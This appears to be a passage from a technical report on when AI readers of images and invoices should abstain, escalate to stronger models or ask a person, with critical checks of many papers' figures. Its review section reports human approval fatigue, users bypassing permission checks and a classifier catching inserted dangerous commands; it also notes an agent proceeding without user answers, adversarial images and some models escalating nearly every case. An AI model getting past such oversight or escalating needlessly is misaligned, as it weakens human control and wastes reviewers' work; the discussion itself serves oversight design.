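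With a single description, the participants correctly identified 18 false or speculative claims and raised 5 false alarms. With the combined descriptions and the list of differences, they identified 91 and raised 13 false alarms. Part of the increase may be because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. Participants gave inconsistency as the reason for 94% of the claims they reported with the combined descriptions, so they would probably have missed any error that all three models made.

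*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) tested disagreement among judges instead of captioners. Five VLMs and three people marked unsupported passages in the same answers about images. On average, 0.11 of the three people marked a character that no VLM flagged, while 2.07 marked a character that all five flagged. But most of the text had no VLM flags, and by these figures that unflagged text contained about 45% of the people's marks.

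The three people often disagreed too. Of the characters that at least one of them marked as wrong, 80% to 86% were marked by only one. A threshold for captions therefore depends much more on whose labels are used to set it than a threshold for invoice totals does.

### Scoring a claim against the image

One way to score a claim is to use a separate model such as CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image. Another is to compare the probability that the VLM gives the claim with the image and without it:

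score = log *p*(claim | image) − log *p*(claim | blank image).

*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) uses this kind of contrast because a claim can be probable just because it is plausible. The contrast does not fully solve the problem, since a photograph of a kitchen may make "There is a sink" more probable than a blank image does, even if no sink is visible.

*IntroConformal* takes both of its signals from the VLM that wrote the caption. The first, semantic stability, compares the model's internal representation of a claim in its last four layers with its representation in the eight layers before them. A large change is meant to indicate an unsupported claim. The second, verification probability, uses the same yes/no self-check that Xie and colleagues used on whole answers, but applies it to each claim. An attacker could design an image to raise that probability.

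The AUROCs on claims from three of its tests were:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5, everyday photographs | Qwen3-VL-8B, everyday photographs | LLaVA-1.5, receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Semantic stability | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Verification probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Verification probability was clearly the best, but it worked less well for the newer model, possibly because a better model's remaining mistakes are more often ones it repeats when asked to verify its claims.

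Any such score should also beat a very simple one, the position of the claim in the caption. VLMs make more mistakes later in a caption, perhaps because they infer new objects from those they have already named. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven detection methods on captions from six VLMs. Position alone had an average AUROC of 0.80, and the best method reached 0.81.

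Some of the methods appear to measure little besides where an object is mentioned in the text. When the researchers deleted the sentences before the mention, the scores from two attention-based methods fell, and the change in position accounted for 93% of the fall in one and 98% in the other. A detector like this is likely to miss a false claim in the first sentence. The study did not test yes/no questions.

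### ConfLVLM and IntroConformal

*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConfLVLM, which applies split conformal prediction to whole captions. For each labelled calibration caption, the software finds the highest score of any false claim, which is the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. With 400 calibration captions and a 10% error limit, it sets the threshold at the 361st smallest of these scores. After claims scoring at or below the threshold are removed, a new caption from the same source has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

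Li and colleagues tested the method on photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Before filtering, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an error, though the paper's abstract gives this figure as the error rate of claims. Filtering with CLIP scores and a 10% limit reduced the figure to 10.0%.

However, a caption with no claims left counts as error-free, and ConfLVLM removed every claim from 57% of the test captions. If about 10 in 100 captions still contained an error, all 10 were among the 43 that still had claims, so about 23% of the captions released contained an error. The guarantee also does not cover omissions. A blind person checking a medicine bottle may come to harm if the system drops a true claim about a warning label, so the shortened caption should indicate that something is missing.

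*IntroConformal* instead limits the average share of false claims per caption, again counting empty captions as zero. The paper calls its method conformal risk control, but the method sets its threshold with a series of tests, as in Learn then Test. Using verification probability on the same benchmark, it emptied only 25% of LLaVA-1.5's captions.

The two guarantees differ, so comparing 57% with 25% could be misleading. But *IntroConformal* also reports that 91% of its captions, counting empty ones, contained no false claims, compared with 90% for ConfLVLM. This means that about 9 of every 75 captions it released, or 12%, contained an error. The lower abstention rate therefore did not lead to more captions with errors.

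The advantage did not hold in every test:

| Test | Captions emptied by ConfLVLM | Captions emptied by IntroConformal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, everyday photographs | 57% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, everyday photographs | 30% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, kinds of birds, cars and dogs | 61% | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5, receipts | 77% | 40% |

A caption that isn't withheld entirely may still lose most of its content. On everyday photographs, 59% of the claims that *IntroConformal* dropped from LLaVA-1.5's captions were true, as were 88% of those it dropped from Qwen3-VL-8B's. For one picture of a pizza, the threshold was 0.940, so the system kept the claim about olives, which scored 0.943, and dropped a true claim about a wine glass, which scored 0.927.

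Claims about mood are a separate problem. The labels count the pizza scene's "cozy and inviting atmosphere" as true but the "camaraderie" in a photograph of baseball players as false. A system could mark such claims as impressions and leave them out of the error rate.

#### Why the guaranteed level was 0.170

Each threshold in *IntroConformal* had to pass a test at a risk limit of 0.10, with a 10% chance of failure. The test adds a margin to the average share of false claims in the calibration captions. For 400 captions, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is

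√[ln(1/0.1) ÷ (2 × 400)] = 0.054,

so a threshold passes if the observed average is at most 0.046.

That margin is large enough for one threshold chosen in advance. But the software could choose among up to 20,000 thresholds, since each of the 400 captions could contain up to 50 claims with different scores. A Bonferroni correction for 20,000 thresholds increases the margin to 0.124. The software kept the smaller margin, so the limit that holds for all thresholds at once is 0.070 higher, or 0.170.

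The limit could not have stayed at 0.10 with this method, because the corrected margin alone is larger than that. Even a calibration set with no false claims would have failed, and certifying anything would have required more than 600 captions. Fixed-sequence testing would have avoided this by keeping the margin at 0.054.

The measured risk was 0.054, well below either limit. The paper also takes the guarantee to mean that at least 83% of retained claims are true, but this does not follow, because empty captions lower the average share of false claims. If a quarter of captions are empty, a limit of 0.170 allows the others to average almost 23% false claims.

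### Looking again at doubtful claims

A doubtful claim need not be dropped if a closer look at the image could settle it. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu et al.) lets the system accept a claim, withhold it, or examine the image again. The system first scores each claim by comparing its probability given the image with its probability given a black image. If the score is borderline, the model also examines five overlapping crops, and the claim keeps its highest score. Other claims skip this step, which limits the extra computation to about two model runs per claim.

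Rechecking every claim with image crops would take more computation and work less well than rechecking only borderline claims. With a guaranteed error limit of 10%, the system could accept 22% of claims when it rechecked all of them, compared with 32% when it rechecked only the borderline ones. Crops can raise the scores of false claims as well as true ones, which forces the system to use a higher acceptance threshold.

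The certified procedure fixes its borderline ranges in advance and corrects for every combination of range and threshold it tries. The uncertified version makes no correction. On the 3,000 claims about objects in photographs, they accepted these shares:

| Error limit | Certified, no second look | Certified, with second look | Uncertified, with second look | Trials in which uncertified exceeded limit |
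|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 32% | 21% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 43% | 11% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 52% | 16% |

The certified versions never exceeded the limit. When the limit was 5%, the second look reduced certified coverage because the system had to correct for 119 combinations. With an equally strict correction, the version without a second look accepted only 4%.

Xu and colleagues also tested claims from captions that LLaVA-1.5 had written itself. They took one object from each of 1,563 captions, and 20.6% of these objects were not in the picture. At a 10% limit, the second look raised certified coverage from 24% to 34%. Neither version could certify any claims at 5%, and both accepted about three-quarters at 20%. The uncertified version accepted 67% at the 10% limit but exceeded that limit in 17% of trials. The test covered only the presence of objects, not colours, counts or actions.

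Mirroring the image works better than blanking it for checking claims about left and right. Blanking barely distinguishes "the cup is left of the plate" from the opposite claim, because both objects disappear. Mirroring makes a true claim about left and right false, so its probability should fall. This raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning images upside down to check "above" and "below" was no better than chance, probably because inverted scenes are rare in VLMs' training data.

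### When picture, sound and text conflict

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests whether models abstain when a video's soundtrack or written description contradicts the picture. The researchers started each test with video, sound and text about the same subject, such as a barking dog, then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. Ten models answered multiple-choice questions about the original subject, with an option to abstain.

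When all three sources conflicted, people judged abstention correct in about 98% of cases. Models abstained less often, from about 14% for the weakest to 81% for Gemini 2.0. But Gemini 2.0 also declined about 44% of questions when one original source remained, while people declined fewer than 2% of those.

The second comparison may be unfair to the models. If a video shows a dog, the sound is a bell and the text describes a guitar, a viewer has no obvious reason to trust one over the others. The answer options probably helped, because usually only one matched anything in the material. Removing the options for two models lowered their accuracy in these cases by more than 60 percentage points. A captioning system has no answer options, so abstaining may be the right choice in these cases.

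A confidence threshold would not have caught most of the failures. Gemini 2.5 answered about 40% of the fully conflicting questions, and its confidence averaged 97% to 98% across the full set of those questions. The models also relied heavily on text. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for video and almost nothing for sound. A misleading title could affect a video caption more than the picture does.

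The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A system can also have the model describe the picture, sound and text in separate calls, then check the resulting claims for contradictions, which avoids relying on the model to detect the conflict.

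## Escalating to a more capable model

When a reading fails its threshold, the system can pass the input to a stronger, more expensive model before sending it to a person. A cascade is a sequence of models, cheapest first, in which each model either answers or passes the input on. It saves money if the cheap models can answer most inputs, and it improves accuracy only on inputs that the stronger model gets right and the cheap ones get wrong.

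### What a cascade costs

Every input pays for the first stage, and escalated inputs also pay for the second. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ the cost of the strong model and *e* the share of inputs escalated, then

cost per input = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

Suppose three cheap models read each invoice field at a cost of 1 each, and the system escalates to a model that costs 20 when they disagree. If the system escalates 10% of fields, the average cost is 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5 per field, compared with 20 for sending every field to the strong model. The saving disappears at an escalation rate of 85%, where 3 + 0.85 × 20 = 20.

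*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) states the same condition in terms of the share of inputs that the first stage answers. The cascade is cheaper only if that share is more than *c*₁/*c*₂, here 15%. A company can measure the share on unlabelled documents before it commits to the design.

The comparison should use the strong model the way the company would run it. Dou and colleagues' method draws 16 samples from each model it consults, and they compare its cost with the cost of drawing 16 samples from a strong model. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-model version of the method on 300 MMLU exam questions. This version got 85.0% of the questions right and cost 34.6 times as much per question as one call to the cheapest model. A single call to the strongest of the three models got 88.3% right and cost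 4.8 times as much as one call to the cheapest.

### Agreement-Based Cascading

Engineers have used cascades since at least 2001, when Paul Viola and Michael Jones built one to find objects in images quickly. Face detectors that escalated on disagreement followed in 2005. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to modern models. Several existing models vote at each level. If a large enough share agree, the system releases their answer. Otherwise, it passes the input to larger models. The method requires a voting threshold but no training.

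Kolawole and colleagues express the cost as a share of the strong model's cost:

*k*^(1 − ρ) × γ + *e*,

where *k* is the number of cheap models, γ the cost of one of them relative to the strong model, and ρ a number from 0, if the models run one after another, to 1, if running them side by side costs no more than running one. (The paper's proposition prints the exponent as ρ, which contradicts its own definition.) With three models, γ = 1/20 and ρ = 0, the formula gives 0.25, the same as 5 out of 20. Running models in parallel saves time, but a company that pays by the token still pays for all three.

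In one of the paper's tests, three small models together cost $0.58 per million tokens, three medium ones $2.58 and the largest model $5.00. Sending an input through all three levels therefore costs $8.16 per million tokens, 63% more than sending it straight to the largest model. If 30% of inputs reached the second level and 10% the third, the average would be about $1.85.

The main reported savings are up to 14-fold in communication between a device and the cloud, threefold in GPU rental, and 2- to 25-fold in fees compared with earlier cascades. The 14-fold figure comes from a task in which models on the device handled 93% of the inputs, so only one in 14 was sent to the cloud.

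The rental figures overstate the savings. Kolawole and colleagues count only the cost of the level that answered each input, although an escalated input has also used every level below it. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they report an average of $0.79 an hour, compared with $2.49 for the best single model. Counting every level used, at the same hourly prices, raises the average to $1.20 and cuts the saving from 68% to 52%. The same correction cuts the saving from 43% to 12% on ImageNet, and from 24% to under 3% on financial tweets. The corrected figures still assume that running several models at one level costs no more than running one.

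Kolawole and colleagues set the voting threshold on about 100 labelled examples, which is too few for payments. Even with no errors on those examples, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### When the stronger model helps

The net gain in correct fields from escalating is the number of errors the strong model corrects minus the number of correct readings it changes to wrong ones. In the invoice example, the 2,000 declined fields contain 420 errors and 1,580 correct readings. If the strong model corrects 300 of the errors and misreads 16 of the fields that were correct, the net gain is 284 fields.

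If the system had picked 2,000 fields at random, they would have contained only about 100 errors. At the same rates, the strong model would correct 71 of them and misread 19 fields that were already right, for a net gain of 52. Any routing signal has to beat random escalation, which improves accuracy whenever the strong model is better on average. A gain over the weak model alone therefore does not show that the signal works.

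Whether a cascade loses accuracy compared with using the strong model for everything depends on the inputs that it keeps back. Kolawole and colleagues show that

cascade's error rate − strong model's error rate = share kept × (first stage's error rate on kept inputs − strong model's error rate on the same inputs).

If the first stage keeps 80% of 10,000 fields a day and misreads 1% of those it keeps, while the strong model would have misread 0.5% of them, the cascade makes 40 more errors a day than the strong model alone. The cascade can also make fewer errors, because several cheap models voting may be more accurate on easy inputs than one expensive model.

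### Disagreement between two copies of one model

A signal that requires extra computation has to beat random escalation by enough to justify that computation. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested a signal that requires little computation, the disagreement between two copies of a model stored at different precisions. Developers often shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. An 8-bit copy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered 8,398 multiple-choice questions, and a 6-bit copy then processed the same questions. The score was the probability that the 6-bit copy gave to options other than the 8-bit copy's answer. Khan and T compared this score with the entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer, which requires no extra computation, and with a second 8-bit run in which the options were shifted by one position.

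The small model got 49.5% of the questions right, and a larger one with 1.7 billion parameters got 67.5%. The table shows the pair's accuracy when each signal was used to select 20% of the questions for the larger model. Compute is measured in passes of the small model, and one pass of the larger model takes as much compute as 3.2 passes of the small one.

| Signal | Cost of the signal | Accuracy, 20% escalated | Accuracy if entropy routing spent the same total |
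|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 53.0% | – |
| Entropy | 0 | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Precision disagreement | 0.76 | 54.7% | 59.3% |
| Option order | 1.00 | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Perfect choice | – | 69.5% | – |

Routing by entropy was less than one percentage point better than chance. Option order was the best real signal, but obtaining it cost 1.00 per question, while the escalations it guided cost only 0.64. With the same total budget, routing by entropy, which adds no cost, could escalate 51% of the questions and perform better than routing by option order.

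This result depends on the small price difference between the two models. By interpolation, entropy would have to escalate about 32.5% of the questions to match option order's 56.7%. Escalating the extra 12.5% of questions costs more than one small-model pass over all the questions if the larger model costs over eight times as much as the small one. The break-even ratio for precision disagreement is about 21. Both figures assume that a more expensive model would correct the same questions, so a company would need to repeat the comparison with its own models.

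The 6-bit copy added little because its score mostly duplicated the entropy score, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as rounding them. On one question about developed countries, the 8-bit copy gave a wrong answer a probability of 97%, and the 6-bit copy gave it 96%. Reordering the options lowered the probability to 29%, which exposed an error that the two copies shared. Shifting an image can expose a misreading in a similar way. Invoice fields have no options to reorder, so the closest equivalent is reading slightly altered crops.

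Even perfect routing could not exceed 76.5% accuracy, because both models got the remaining questions wrong. Only the larger model was right on 27% of the questions, and only the smaller one was right on 9%.

### Error rates across stages

A company that wants at most 1% of released fields to be wrong has to know how the stages combine. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues built a cascade of language models that grade other models' answers, with a guarantee of agreement with human graders. Fixed-sequence testing sets each model's threshold to limit the error rate among that model's accepted answers. Wu and colleagues report that this cut the use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%.

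If every stage keeps the error rate among its accepted answers within the same limit, the whole system does too, because its error rate is a weighted average of the stages' rates. Suppose the first stage accepts 8,000 fields with 80 errors, and the strong model accepts 1,500 of the remaining 2,000 with 15 errors. Each stage has a 1% error rate, and so does the whole system, with 95 errors in 9,500 fields. However, the chance of certifying a threshold that exceeds the error limit can add up across stages, so a company that accepts a 5% chance of this overall should allow each of two stages 2.5%.

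The strong model's threshold must also be set using escalated inputs. In the example, the strong model misreads 136 of the 2,000 escalated fields (120 uncorrected errors and 16 new ones), or 6.8%, although its error rate on ordinary fields may be far lower. A threshold set using ordinary fields would be too loose.

This makes labels scarce at the second stage. With 2,000 labelled fields and a first stage that accepts 70% of them, only 600 reach the strong model. To certify a 1% limit at the 2.5% level, the strong model would have to accept at least 368 of these with no errors. Once the first threshold is fixed, the company can label more escalated fields without labelling more easy ones.

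### Accepting only one-value sets

Dou and colleagues replace the confidence threshold with a conformal prediction set at each stage:

1. The stage's model answers the question 16 times.
2. Each possible answer gets a score of 1 minus its share of the samples.
3. All answers that score at or below a calibrated threshold enter the set.
4. If the set holds one answer, the cascade releases it. Otherwise the question goes to the next model.

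If a model gives four options 10, 4, 1 and 1 votes, their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. A threshold of 0.5 leaves one option in the set, so the cascade stops, while a threshold of 0.8 leaves two, so it escalates.

When the cascade releases a wrong answer at some stage, that stage's set must have left out the right one. Each stage's set leaves out the right answer on at most a share α of all inputs, so a cascade with *K* stages releases wrong answers on at most *K* × α of all inputs. To keep wrong answers to at most 1% of inputs with two models, each stage needs α = 0.5%.

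This limit applies to marginal risk, so with two stages at α = 5%, a cascade that accepts only half its inputs may be wrong on up to 20% of the answers it accepts.

Dou and colleagues also give a tighter limit of α for the whole cascade. This limit assumes that each set misses the right answer for at most a share α of the inputs on which its stage stops. Conformal prediction does not guarantee this, since misses can concentrate in one-value sets. The experiments also count against the assumption, which would keep the miss rate over all inputs to at most 10% at α = 10%. The measured rate was above 12% in seven of 72 tests, including one on 2,929 medical questions, where it was 13.0%.

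Strict limits can also stop a model from accepting any answers. An answer that never appears in the samples has a score of 1, the highest possible. If the right answer is missing from the samples for more than a share α of the calibration questions, the threshold rises to 1 and every option enters every set, so the model accepts nothing. Even at α = 10%, none of the four small models tested accepted any questions on five of the 18 question sets. Each systematic error in an extraction model would have the same effect, because the right value would be missing from all 16 readings.

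The paper reports higher accuracy than the best simpler cascade in 49 of the 72 tests, after choosing both methods' settings on the test data. The stated rule, which picks the most frequent answer in a set, doesn't fully explain these results. Unless a set is empty, it contains the most frequent answer, so the rule is the same as an ordinary majority vote. Yet where the cascade escalated every question, its accuracy differed from that of a majority vote by the same strong model, in one case by 5.3 percentage points. Ties or differences in the software may be responsible.

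### Dividing an error budget

Sun and colleagues limit marginal risk, as Dou and colleagues do, but divide the limit among the stages. At most one stage accepts each input, so the stages' contributions to marginal risk add up exactly. For example, limits of 0.6% and 0.4% for two stages give a total limit of 1%.

The method fixes all thresholds and budgets first, then tests each stage on fresh labelled data. Each stage must meet its budget under the conformal risk control formula. Its accepted errors are counted over all test inputs, including those that never reached it. The system uses the cascade only if every stage passes. The proof adds up the limits for each stage and holds even if errors are correlated across stages.

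However, the proof counts a failed test as zero loss, so the limit applies to the average over cascades that pass and cascades that never run. If a cascade had an even chance of passing, the cascades put into use could have an average loss of twice the budget. An exact binomial test avoids this by limiting the chance that an unsafe cascade passes.

The main experiments used a budget of 45%, far too loose for most extraction work, and the middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on all three tests:

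| Questions | Cascade: accuracy | Cascade: cost | Middle model alone: accuracy | Middle model alone: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

Each test had 300 questions, so the difference on MMLU may be chance, but the difference on GSM8K is too large to be chance. A cascade can do worse than the next model up used alone if its first model is weak and accepts many wrong answers, so a company should test each model alone before combining them.

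In the MMLU results, the stages' contributions added up to about 40% on the certification questions, but the cascade's accepted errors came to only 17% on the test questions. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap, so the two sets of questions probably did not meet the guarantee's requirement that they be exchangeable.

Giving each stage its own risk budget reveals which stage is failing, but a cascade can then fail even when its total risk is acceptable. On GSM8K with a 25% budget, the total risk was 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the last stage reached 3.12%, above its 3.07% share. A company that needs only one limit can treat the whole cascade as a single system. It fixes the order in which it will loosen the thresholds, runs every labelled field through the complete cascade, and applies fixed-sequence testing to all accepted answers together. This directly limits the error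 rate among accepted answers.

### When the last model is also unsure

None of these guarantees covers an answer from the last model that fails that model's own test. In that case, Dou and colleagues return the strongest model's most frequent answer. Sun and colleagues return the most confident answer from any stage and count it as zero loss even if it is wrong. In their run of the three-stage Conformal Cascade, 13.7% of the questions ended in this fallback. Wu and colleagues discard the question instead.

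For a payment, the last model should have a threshold like any other, and a field that fails it should go to a person, marked as unread. In the example, the strong model accepts 1,500 of the 2,000 escalated fields and leaves 500 for the clerk. At $1 a check, this saves $1,500 a day. The strong model's 15 accepted errors cost $50 each, or $750, so the company gains $750 a day before paying for the model. Sending fields to a stronger model instead of a person saves money only if fewer than 2% of the fields it accepts are wrong, because at 2% the errors would cost the full $1,500.

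### Whether the models should see each other's answers

Consensus Entropy gives the stronger model the image and all the earlier readings, while Wu and colleagues' cascade gives it only the question. There seems to be little direct evidence on which works better. Conflicting readings, such as INV-10482 and INV-10432, can direct the stronger model to the digit in dispute, but they may also lead it to choose between two wrong values or repeat a plausible one without reading the page.

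For identifiers and amounts, it is safer for the more capable model to read the image first without seeing the earlier readings, so that its answer is independent of them. If its answer matches none of them, a second call can show the model all the candidates and ask it to compare them with the image. Answers from that second call need their own threshold.

The strong model can also pass information back to the weak one. Wu and colleagues have the strong model write a short strategy for each question it answers, and the weak model receives the strategies for the most similar past questions. In their tests, this cut calls to the strong model by up to 48%. The same approach might suit invoices, because a supplier's unusual layout recurs every month. But a wrong strategy could cause the same error on every later invoice from that supplier, and each added strategy changes the weak model's inputs.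 In their theory, Wu and colleagues keep the old threshold and assume that the strategies reduce the number of wrong answers above it. That assumption may not hold for a company's invoices, so the company should add strategies in batches and retest the threshold on newly labeled invoices after each batch.

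## Human review and confirmation before action

In the invoice example, the strong model leaves 500 fields a day for the clerk. A system can make three different requests of a person, and they don't all suit the same reviewer:

| Request | Example | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a value | Is this invoice number INV-10482 or INV-10432? | Anyone who can see the page |
| Supply what is missing | What is the purchase order number for this invoice? | The buyer or the supplier |
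| Approve an action | Should the company pay €12,500.00 to this account? | Someone with authority over the money |

A clerk can check an uncertain invoice number against the scan, but can't find a purchase order number there if the supplier never printed one. A manager who knows the supplier and expects the invoice may approve the payment without comparing the amount with the page. That approval authorizes the payment but doesn't show that the system read the amount correctly, so the approval screen should display the source image beside the amount.

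### When a confirmation pays for itself

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies Chow's rule to AI agents that can either act on a prediction or hand the decision to a person. If a wrong payment costs $2,000 and a confirmation costs $1, the company should ask for confirmation whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.05%. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low takes about 5,990 accepted examples with no errors, or about 9,500 with one error. The company has to collect these examples again if it changes its extraction model. It is therefore more practical to require confirmation for all costly or irreversible actions, whatever the confidence score.

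The rule can depend on the payment amount. If 1% of readings are wrong, a $1 confirmation pays for itself on average when an error costs more than $100. The company could release small payments based on the score alone and require approval for larger ones, for any payment to a new bank account and for anything it can't reverse. One confirmation can cover a whole payment. If the day's 10,000 fields come from 500 invoices, checking the payee, account and amount together takes just under three hours at 20 seconds per invoice.

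### What a full queue does

Checking single fields takes longer. At 20 seconds each, the 2,000 fields that the first model declines each day would take about 11 hours. (The $1 price of a check covers supervision and the delay to the payment as well as 20 seconds of wages.) A clerk who spends seven hours a day on checks gets through 1,260 fields. That leaves 740 unchecked each day, so after five days the backlog is 3,700 fields, nearly three days' work.

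One response is to loosen the threshold until the staff can keep up with the review queue. If the system declines only 1,260 fields, it releases about 158 errors a day instead of 80, and its selective risk rises from 1% to 1.8%. Any certificate for a 1% limit applied to the old threshold and doesn't cover the new one. At $50 each, the extra 78 errors cost $3,900 a day, while the skipped checks save $740, so a second clerk would be much cheaper.

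The clerk can also work faster, which is harder to notice because the system's own error figures stay the same. Checking all 2,000 fields in seven hours allows 12.6 seconds for each. These fields contain 420 errors. If a hurried clerk misses one in five, 84 pass review, which is more than the 80 that the system releases without review.

During a temporary backlog, the company can sort the queue by expected loss, which is the chance of error times its cost, and leave the least risky fields for later. Unchecked fields should stay pending even if the time for review runs out. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can in some cases proceed when the user does not respond to a request for feedback, though it needs the user's input for tasks such as checking out a shopping cart. Proceeding without an answer may be acceptable for a web search,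 but it would defeat the purpose of a payment approval.

### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Evidence from programming suggests that people often approve requests without reading them closely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless.

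Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

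These figures are limited evidence about clerks. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support a product decision and does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

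Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. They may read plans more closely, or a plan may contain more to disagree with. Frequent approval requests lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the gradual loss of attention "approval fatigue".

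As in Lonkar's version of the cost rule, a reviewer's mistakes make a check less worthwhile. If *d* is the share of wrong values that the reviewer catches, a confirmation pays only when

(1 − *q*) × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is still the chance that the reading is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of asking.

For the $2,000 payment, asking for confirmation is justified above a 0.05% chance of error if the reviewer catches every error. That threshold rises to 0.37% if the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, and to 1% if the reviewer catches 5%. Each extra request may lower *d*, the share of errors caught, for all the others, so adding requests can make the existing ones less valuable.

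A company can estimate *d* by adding invoices with known errors to the queue and blocking payment on them. It should estimate *d* separately for corrections and approvals. About one in five fields in the correction queue is wrong, so the clerk is regularly reminded to look carefully. In a payment queue with a 0.5% error rate, the clerk would see about 199 correct payments for every error.

### What to show the reviewer

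The screen should show an enlarged crop of the value with its label and surroundings, and the whole page should be one click away. A tight crop can mislead the reviewer. In the bank study by Jin and colleagues, a VLM mistook the printing date for the issue date, and a crop of the printing date alone would have matched the VLM's reading exactly.

When models disagree, the screen should show the competing readings and highlight the character that differs. Showing them in random order, without their scores, keeps the reviewer from just picking the one the system scored highest. The reviewer also needs options for "neither" and "illegible", since both readings may be wrong. The captioning study by Chen and colleagues found that listing differences can help blind and low-vision readers a great deal.

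A flag should give a reason that shows the reviewer where to look, such as "two models read the eighth character differently" or "the total does not match the line items", rather than just "low confidence".

Showing the clerk where models disagree cannot reveal an error when they all return the same wrong value. For bank account numbers and other fields where a mistake would be serious, the clerk can instead type the value from the image before seeing the system's reading, and software can compare the two. This takes longer, but it makes the clerk read the value.

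### Early systems that asked for help

Sending disagreements to a person predates today's language models. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) paired an image classifier with a second one and sent an image to a person whenever their top answers differed. The classifiers disagreed on 23.3% of the images in a standard ImageNet test. If the person always answered correctly, the first classifier's error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Having the person review the same number of randomly chosen images would lower it to 19.3%. The abstract's figures, a fall from 8.0% to 2.8%, count an answer as right if the correct label is among the classifier's top five.

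The classifiers gave the same top answer for the other 76.7% of images, and 14% of those answers were wrong. A reviewer who saw only the disagreements would have missed these errors, even with perfect judgment.

Fridman and colleagues also compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of a separate neural network. The difference between the two, summed over one second, predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether automated steering would end in the next five seconds because the driver took over or the car handed back control. A screen in a test car showed both steering commands and a warning when they diverged.

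Even at that accuracy, about four in five warnings would be false if the 6,500 such events in the data were spread over the study's 420 hours of driving and the system was wrong 9.6% of the time both before these events and during normal driving. Drivers might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave the person a choice between specific actions. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

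1. A language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. A threshold from conformal prediction, set on 400 labelled examples, decides which options enter the prediction set.
4. If the set holds one action, the robot carries it out. If it holds more, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one or stops the task.

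If a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot can ask which one the person means.

Set coverage is more useful here than in automatic release, because a person chooses when the set contains more than one action. If that person always chooses correctly, the plan fails only when the set leaves out the right action. As with other one-value sets, the guarantee does not limit the error rate when the robot acts without asking. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% without help, but it asked for help in 67% of them. If all the failures had occurred in the 33% of trials where it did not ask, it would have failed in 39% of those.

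The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because a correct plan can still fail in execution. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly. A system that reads documents can't make the equivalent assumption, since misreading the page is the main error it needs to catch.

### When the model decides whether to ask

KnowNo sets its threshold from labelled data, but many newer agents let a language model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this decision. The models predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, film preferences and whether people would label a comment toxic. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple predictor on similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its own prediction or escalate.

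DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% and 81% for two sizes of Qwen3.5. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning the fitted trend would have them escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a company that replaces its model could double its clerks' workload, or release many more errors, without changing any setting.

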